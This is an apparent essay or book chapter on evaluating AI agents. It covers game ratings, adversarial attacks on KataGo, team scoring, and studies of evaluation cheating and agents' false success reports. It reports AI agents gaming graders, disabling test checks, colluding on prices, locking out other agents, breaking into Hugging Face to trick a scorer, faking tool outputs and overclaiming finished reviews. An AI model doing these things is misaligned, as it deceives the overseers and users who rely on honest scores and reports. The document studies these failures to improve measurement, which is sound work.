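A model's rating can differ even between two sides of the same game. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten mostly small models on 22 social games. In one of them, Resistance, some players are secretly spies, and the others must keep them off the teams that go on missions. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of all the models when it played for the resistance, 1296, but a middling 1076 as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar rating as a spy, 1050, but only 603 for the resistance. A single rating for Resistance would combine two skills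 whose balance varies widely between these models.

SocialGym ranks the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, last overall, but the model came first in three games, including Sheriff of Nottingham, where merchants smuggle goods past an inspector and may offer bribes. When merchants offered a bribe, 85% of their bags contained contraband. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of bribed bags, whereas GPT-5-mini inspected 20% and usually took the money. On average, taking a bribe earned the inspector more gold than inspecting the bag, but it let the smuggler earn even more, and the player with the most gold wins.

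The rules for winning can also penalise a reasonable decision. In SocialGym's bargaining game, two players divide ten tokens, and both get nothing if they reject a split. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o accepted 22%. GPT-4o won 76% of its games and GPT-5-mini 56%, because the game compares the two players' totals. But accepting three tokens instead of none would be better for a customer who wanted the agent to get as much as possible.

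### Exploitability

A win rate averages over opponents, but a defender may care only about the worst one. *Exploitability* measures how much a player loses against a *best response*, the opponent strategy that does most damage to it. In a game that treats both players alike, perfect play guarantees an expected result of at least 50%, so

exploitability = 50% − win rate against the best response

A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 50 points, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every time. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of zero. In a pool of random players, both would have a win rate of 50%, so a rating would not distinguish them.

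A player can have low exploitability without winning often. When He and colleagues added a player that moves at random, the median model rated 125 points above it overall, but only ten points above it in simple matrix games. Random play is an equilibrium in two of these games, rock-paper-scissors and a game of choosing the less popular option, so nobody can beat it by much in either.

Measuring exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to a player's strategy, which is impractical in most games. Evaluators usually train an opponent against a fixed copy of the player instead. As with attacks on a defended system, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability.

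The best-known example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than the best people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network during training but couldn't change it. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which puts KataGo's exploitability above 47 percentage points.

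The opponent won by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. The opponent plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it easily. The opponent, KataGo and an amateur therefore form a cycle like that of A, B and C, but with even more lopsided results. KataGo's ratings from ordinary games did not reveal the weakness, because none of its usual opponents played that way. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

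*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by members of the same group, examined three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developers had trained it on hand-built positions resembling the attack. The researchers tried repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but new opponents trained against each program won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the successful attacks were variations on capturing a ring of stones.

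An evaluator who tested the repaired programs only against the original opponent would have concluded that the repair worked. Go should be an easy case, since its rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself without limit. The result shows that an agent with a very high rating can still have a serious weakness, though it doesn't show that agents in other settings have one as serious.

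### Scoring a team

When agents work as a team, the evaluator has to divide credit for one result among several agents. Many tests avoid this problem by using the same model for every agent on a team, as He et al. and Plomecka et al. do in their team games. The score then measures how well a model works with copies of itself, which may differ from how well it works with other models or with people.

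Copies also tend to act alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started a software project at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. A team of copies therefore has less variety than its size suggests, and when one member makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too.

Even with identical teammates, an evaluator can count the result of a match too many times. In Plomecka and colleagues' two-against-two games, the scheduler recorded each match as four results, one for each pair of opponents, so the confidence it calculated was too high. In their simulation of one of these games, a word-guessing game, the scheduler ordered some pairs of agents with at least 95% confidence. The order of these pairs was wrong 1.68% of the time with four records per match and 0.26% of the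 time with one. The published ratings use one record per match.

If the teammates are different, the evaluator can estimate a member's contribution by removing it. Suppose that X alone completes 20% of a set of tasks, Y alone completes 50%, and together they complete 60%. Adding X to Y brings ten points, but X on its own brings 20. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages these contributions over every order in which the members could have joined:

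credit for X = ½ × 20 + ½ × (60 − 50) = 15 points

credit for Y = ½ × 50 + ½ × (60 − 20) = 45 points

The credits add up to the team's 60%. Calculating them exactly requires a success rate for every possible line-up, and a team of ten has 1,023 of those. The credits also apply only to this team. If an agent with the same skills as X replaced Y, the pair might complete no more tasks than X does alone, and X's credit would then fall to ten points.

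### How partners change the score

The information teammates share can matter more than any one teammate's skill. In one test, He and colleagues replayed Werewolves, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden werewolves, without the discussion phase. One villager, the Seer, can inspect other players but could no longer share the results. Teams of GPT-5-mini villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it. Both figures are success rates under particular rules about who may talk, not measures of the model's true skill at the game.

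A team can also win because of its own weakness. In the game Insider, players ask questions to find a secret word and then try to identify the one player who already knew it. Everyone loses if the group never finds the word, so the insider has to help without standing out. Qwen3-1.7B's players asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to say the word, which revealed who the insider was. They caught the insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini's players. A score based only on captures would rank the team that asked worse questions first.

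Anthropic measured how much an unreliable partner reduces an agent's accuracy. The agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but it could in principle detect the liar because the reports overlapped. As Anthropic raised that rate, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Most of that difference would not have appeared if all four scouts had been honest.

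Another of Anthropic's experiments included a control condition that makes the team's score much easier to interpret. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had facts of its own that the group needed to find the right one. In 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had it, and the groups failed because they did not share it or did not act on it. If the trials were independent, the 95% intervals would be at most about five points either way, so chance can't account for gaps this large.

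### When a group is compared with separate agents

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The group's total is nearly 13 times as high, but the totals alone may not show how much cooperation improved the agents' productivity.

But the group processed 27 million tokens and the separate agents 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the group found 9.9 flaws and the separate agents 3.2, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of three. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the separate agents were told to look. Without those, the group found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on that basis. The remaining difference might come from cooperation, the freedom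 to choose where to search, or chance. Another agent decided which of the group's reports were valid and new, so its errors also affect the total.

The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, which is a stronger reason to use both than the 266 is to use the group. To find out whether cooperation itself helps, an evaluator would have to give both sets of agents the same directories, token budget and judge, let the separate agents choose where to look, and run each set several times.

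Agents can score well on a measure of teamwork when they mostly work separately. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game and recorded what share of their proposed code changes entered the shared project. As the groups grew, that share fell steeply for two older models. It stayed high for Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files and had few conflicts with the others. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share with much joint work on the same files. All the groups, including Sonnet 5's, produced poor games.

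### What multi-agent evaluations measure

Most published evaluations of groups of agents measure miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. A 2025 literature search that began with 500 papers found 32 multi-agent evaluations of language models. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination and only five measured collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Some papers covered more than one kind of failure. One person classified them, often from the abstract alone, so the counts are approximate, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by classification errors.

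All five collusion evaluations used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf. These games are easy to grade because the rules determine the winner. Players are also told to deceive each other, so a high score is evidence that an agent can deceive or keep a secret with its allies, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in a job where nobody asked it to.

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices is weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price. Anthropic gives no collusion rate for either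 condition, so the experiment shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

Anthropic tested conflict between agents by giving three copies of a model orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and sorted the results by how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. But in some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent had locked the others out before restoring their access. Grading only how each run ended would count those runs as truces and miss the lockout.

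## When the agent breaks the rules of the test

A grade based only on how a run ended also misses *cheating*, in which the agent reaches the graded result by an illegitimate shortcut. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, or one that the rules explicitly forbid, which the agent takes to reach its goal by a route the task should not permit. METR (2026) similarly defines cheating on its software tasks as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Neither definition requires intent to deceive. Do-nothing programs can reveal that a grader would reward cheating, but only transcripts of real agents' runs show how often agents cheat.

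### Ingenuity or cheating

Hacking exercises reward unexpected solutions, so cheating can be hard to distinguish from ingenuity. Suppose a cryptography exercise requires the agent to find the prime factors of a very large number, and the agent looks the number up in FactorDB, a public database of known factorizations. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* treats this as a legitimate use of the internet, like reading software documentation. If the agent instead finds somebody's write-up of the exercise and copies the flag, it is cheating. An agent that uses FactorDB still has to work out that the exercise depends on factoring that number.

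The other case comes from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which the agent must use a particular known weakness to cause a visible effect, such as making a server stop responding. CAISI's original instructions limited agents to the information and files provided. Read literally, that ruled out downloading the target's source code to study it, which human security researchers often do. The instructions did not require the agent to use the weakness, so an agent that overwhelmed the server with data broke no written rule. CAISI considers downloading the source code reasonable and overwhelming the server cheating, and it has rewritten the instructions to make this clear.

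A cheating rate therefore depends partly on how the rules are written. METR believes that the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts can also change how often a model cheats.

### Solution contamination and grader gaming

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two classes. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score well without doing the intended task. CAISI searched its old transcripts for both with a tool built on language models, and people then checked every case of successful cheating. The table shows the share of all runs that succeeded by cheating.

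| Benchmark | Class | What agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Grader gaming | Crashed the server without using the weakness | 4.8% |

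These figures are lower bounds, because the search tool may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models, which hides larger effects on individual ones. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini and raised its score by one percentage point. Both cases of contamination came from o3 and raised its score by 0.4 points. The other three models gained nothing. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. The set has only 15 tasks, so one faulty task can add almost seven points to the score of any agent that notices the fault.

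Even a small gain from cheating makes a comparison unfair to models that do the task as intended. The gain can be much larger than in CAISI's transcripts. NIST's *Background* to the same study cites Scale AI, another evaluator of AI models, which caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may come from the loss of legitimate help.

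Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. CAISI searched the Cybench transcripts of 14 models for guessing. All 14 had tried at least once to guess a flag from the exercise's description, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the test files on at least one task. The edits didn't raise their scores, because the harness restores those files before grading. Failed attempts to cheat don't inflate a success rate, and they may lower it by using up the agent's time.

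### How often models try to cheat

AISI's study measured how often models attempted to cheat. Its tests resemble the flag exercise, but each has a stated scope and rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language-model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked any attempt. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates. The table's Wilson intervals treat each model's 475 runs as independent, and would be wider if many runs repeated the same tasks.

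| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the three GPT models could easily change in a second test. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly cheated by searching the internet or attacking systems outside the exercise, while the Claude models more often got around the restrictions of their own test environment. So cutting off the internet would probably reduce cheating by some models more than others.

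AISI calls these figures lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It estimated how many by testing the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified. People may have overlooked the subtlest cases too, so the real miss rate could be higher than this estimate. The figures are lower bounds only if the monitor rarely flags honest runs, and AISI revised it several times to try to ensure this. If the monitor caught 80% of cheating runs and never flagged an honest one, a measured rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of 15.8%. If it also flagged 5% of honest runs, the true rate would be 10.1%.

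Both news reports describe these rates as how often the models "cheated", but the rates also count failed attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, its reported results contain no undetected cheating. So a model may try to cheat in one run out of eight and still have an accurate published success rate, provided the reviewers caught every attempt that worked. AISI can't be certain that they did, and it expects detection to become harder as models become more capable.

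When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but called it permitted. AISI says this may be a real misunderstanding, which is plausible given how unclear CAISI's rules had been.

The models' written reasoning was not much better as evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it sets how much it reasons at each step. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In some cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

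AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it attributes the differences between models largely to training. However, NIST's *Background* cites a study in which more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The two findings are compatible because cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task, and more capable agents are better at finding a way to do it. They can often solve ordinary tasks without cheating. AISI's sample of five models from two companies is also too small to reveal a modest trend.

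A configuration error made one of AISI's own exercises impossible to complete. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives further evidence that difficulty matters. It reports a test of whether models go beyond their intended scope when tasks are difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, nearly four times the rate at which AISI caught it attempting to cheat. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, so an outside evaluator would need to repeat it before anyone could treat the 0% result as settled.

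### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

After finding the runs in which the agent cheated, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's result varied more than twentyfold depending on that decision.

METR reports a model's *time horizon* instead of a plain success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. The agent then makes six runs at every task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

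chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task for a person and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours describes how hard a task the agent can manage about half the time. It doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, and agents usually finish much sooner than people do.

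In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
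| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice, and cheats successfully three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If the model had kept to the rules in the three runs where it cheated, it might have succeeded in none of them or all of them, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 17% to 67%.

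Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring how often a model completes tasks as instructed. But it underestimates what the model could do, because it assumes the model would have failed every task it cheated on, and some agents take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved. Counting cheating as success assumes the model would have solved all of those tasks, which credits it with skills it hasn't shown.

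Dropping the runs in which the model cheated is neutral only if, without cheating, it would have done as well in them as in its honest runs at the same task. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the dropped runs would have been failures, so the estimate is too high. Excluding crashed runs causes the same error. Dropping runs also removes a task if the model cheated in all six runs at it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work.

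The suite also has only five tasks, out of 228, that take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. At six runs each, those tasks provide thirty runs, so rescoring a handful of them can shift the curve substantially. METR regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rank could depend on which rule is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. Its true figure could also be lower than 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success under all three rules.

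METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, rather than on its own test. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help measure long horizons, but an evaluator still has to choose how to score an agent that cheats on them.

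### Cheating built into the scaffold

Sometimes the shortcut is already in the scaffold when the run begins, so Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* distinguishes "reward hacking" by the model from "cheating" by the submitter. It defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole, most often by finding a solution on the internet. It defines cheating as altering the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent information about particular tasks. Both count as cheating under AISI's broader definition if the agent then uses the shortcut, but only reward hacking is evidence about the model's behaviour.

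The maintainers describe several cases. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the program of its agent, OB-1. The maintainers removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test files during its setup, which QuantFlow called an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, begins each run by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it copied a solution from the internet into that file. The maintainers changed the scores of those runs to zero.

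In 2026, outside auditors corrected the same kind of result differently, by replacing the affected runs with results from a clean scaffold. The entry's score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%, equivalent to losing nine of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and it dropped from first place to fourteenth. Scoring the affected runs as zero would also have removed credit for tasks the model could have solved honestly. The auditors' figure is therefore a better estimate of what the entry would have scored without the shortcut, as long as the clean scaffold is otherwise as good as the original.

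Breaking a rule doesn't always change the ranking. In an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, OpenBlock altered the time limits for its agent, OB-1, and said it had not known this was forbidden. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) records that OB-1 again scored highest after OpenBlock resubmitted it with the correct limits. Without the second submission, readers could not have told whether the first score depended on the extra time.

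The maintainers now require a full transcript for every successful run and have a language model check each one for reward hacking. Checking only successful runs is enough to protect the score, since a failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise it, but these checks can't show how often agents try to cheat.

Rerunning a test without the loophole avoids the choice among METR's three rules, but closing the loophole can change what the test measures. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, and in its cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software packages and visit only approved sites. These limits stop agents from looking up most solutions, but they also remove resources that a real attacker would have, so the measured success rate may be too low. CAISI suggests finding and discarding rule-breaking runs afterwards if they are rare, and adding a judge that marks them as failures if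 they are common. The choice between these two methods hardly affects the average score when agents cheat in 0.2% of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 71 hours with the cheating runs discarded and 11.3 hours with them counted as failures.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and within hours they had a general method of cheating. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Because the agents shared information, their runs were not independent,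 and a success could reflect another agent's discovery. Failures were misleading too, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained false tool outputs that agents had produced on purpose. The false outputs that the investigators saw were obvious trials, and the investigators found no successful edits to the original records, but an evaluator who trusted the tool outputs in those transcripts would have misread what the agents did.

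## When agents report their own success

Models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them, and their unprompted reports can be wrong even when they followed the rules. *False success* is an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows that it did not. *Overclaiming* is reporting more work than the agent did, such as saying it reviewed 100 files when it opened only 80. An *honest failure* is a failure that the agent reports.

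Overclaiming and false success can occur separately. An agent that says it reviewed every file but skipped 20 overclaims, even if its review misses nothing important. An agent can also do everything it describes and be wrong about the result. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents that use websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a confirmation that the researchers had forged, and declared the task finished without checking the order.

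### How an agent's account affects the figures

Many harnesses rely on the agent to signal that a run is over. In the same browser test, four of the six agents that read pages as text sent this signal in at least 99% of runs on websites that the researchers had altered to make the tasks harder. Between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. An evaluator who counted the signal as success would have reported a success rate of nearly 100% for agents that actually succeeded in about 15% to 46% of runs.

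Relying on an agent's own report of success can also make the success rate too low. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a test of agents that act in simulated physical spaces, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but did not report success in 201 of them.

Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their reports of success. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared the final claims of agents controlling a robot with the results of an independent checking program. Across three configurations with 75 attempts each, claims of failure were right 40 times out of 42 and claims of success 120 times out of 147. In the other 36 attempts, the agent made no explicit claim.

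An agent's account of its work may also influence a language-model judge that reads the transcript, or another agent that builds on that account. An error in the account can then affect the result even if the harness ignores the completion signal.

### False success after failed runs

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report success after failing. The main data are 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The benchmark's grader had failed 1,730 of these runs because the environment did not end in the required state. Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. A message counted as a false success if it contained a claim of success, such as "has been processed", and no admission of difficulty, such as "I cannot". It counted as an honest failure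 if it contained only an admission, and as ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

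In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests that this may suppress false success, but only as a hypothesis, because there is just one such domain, with 15 false successes. The search phrases may also explain part of the difference. Many concern refunds, bookings and orders, so they could miss a false claim to have repaired a phone connection. But even if all the ambiguous telecom failures were false successes, the share would be only 21%.

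A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. That check covered only the wording of the messages, but the label also depends on the grade. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half the airline tasks of the original τ-bench. If any such faults remain in τ²-bench, some true claims will have counted as false successes.

Advani's other data set avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, a test of agents that manage simulated email, shopping and payments, the agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never reported failure.

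These percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how far to trust an agent that claims success. That also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds in a share *a* of its runs, always reports its successes, and claims success in a share *f* of its failures, then

share of success claims that are false = *f* × (1 − *a*) / (*a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

On τ²-bench, agents succeeded in 82% of runs and falsely claimed success in 36% of failures, so about 7% of their success claims would be false. In the two AppWorld designs, agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those entries were false. The AppWorld percentage is higher partly because those agents claimed success more often after failing, but mainly because they failed far more often.

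### Why judges miss false claims

Advani also tested whether language-model judges could detect false claims of success. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across five judge models and five prompts, the best score on τ²-bench was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

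The judges seem to have treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had completed the task. They rated failed runs that ended with a claim of success as more complete than failed runs that ended with an admission of failure. Hiding the closing message raised the best judge's score from 0.58 to 0.64.

Much of the classifier's advantage came from training on labelled runs in the same domain. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70, little better than the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the score rose to about 0.8.

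Two of Advani's other comparisons are less informative. One finds that if reviewers check the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier and about 45% of those used to test the judge. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs. The other comparison uses AppWorld, where the judges' best score was 0.54. All the runs they saw there were failures. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and reported the outcome honestly in the other half. A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed the task, would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

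The judges were also fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had better results with GPT-6 Astra. They gave it coding agents' reports together with the records of the work, and compared its findings with their own labels for 2,356 claims. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave it a list of typical kinds of misstatement and had it check each claim against the records for them, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The team wrote both the list and the labels, which may have favoured the second method. Still, the result suggests that judges can do better than their poor scores on τ²-bench.

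### Claiming a full review after a partial one

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied overclaiming on tasks that the agents could have completed. They gave twelve models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 files of mathematical proofs. They then searched the transcripts to see which files' contents had reached the agent or its subagents, which are helper agents that can do part of the work. They counted a file as read if even one line of it had reached any of these agents.

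Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language-model judge compared the agents' reports with the lists of unread files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review. It didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading. Misleading reports ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

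Grok 4.6 ranks as the most honest model if only explicit false claims count, but Opus 5 ranks first if silence about unfinished work counts too. Grok made explicit false claims in 10% of its incomplete runs and did not mention the unfinished work in another 66%. Opus 5 made false claims in 59% and was never silent.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to see how an incomplete review could harm a user. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review did even worse, missing 77%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

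In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete runs from 342 to 195 out of 600, but raised the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report from 81% to 94%. Because fewer runs were incomplete, the share of all runs with a misleading report still fell from 46% to about 30%.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but they did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its graders had rewarded o3 for attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. This training may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early on a task that can be completed.

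The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed large collections of files with scattered defects, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the review tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Why the rates range from 2% to 96%

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. It used a language-model judge to detect "overselling", in which the agent gives the user a better impression of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports. The judge flagged some overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions. The rate of about 2% in Transluce's summary counts only severe cases in SWE-chat, in which the overselling was flagrant or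 had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

Yang and colleagues found a similar rate on SWE-chat, where human annotators identified at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of 435 work reports. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since a session can contain several reports. Longer reports and sessions also have more chances to include an error. The reports in Yang and colleagues' detection test averaged about six checkable claims, and most claims were accurate.

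| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | False success | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, customer service | False success | All runs | 6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review, or silence about a gap | Incomplete runs | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All runs | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Work reports | 37% |
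| Transluce, SWE-chat | Any overselling | Sessions | 35% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | Sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce, own sessions | Any overselling | Sessions | 5.7% |

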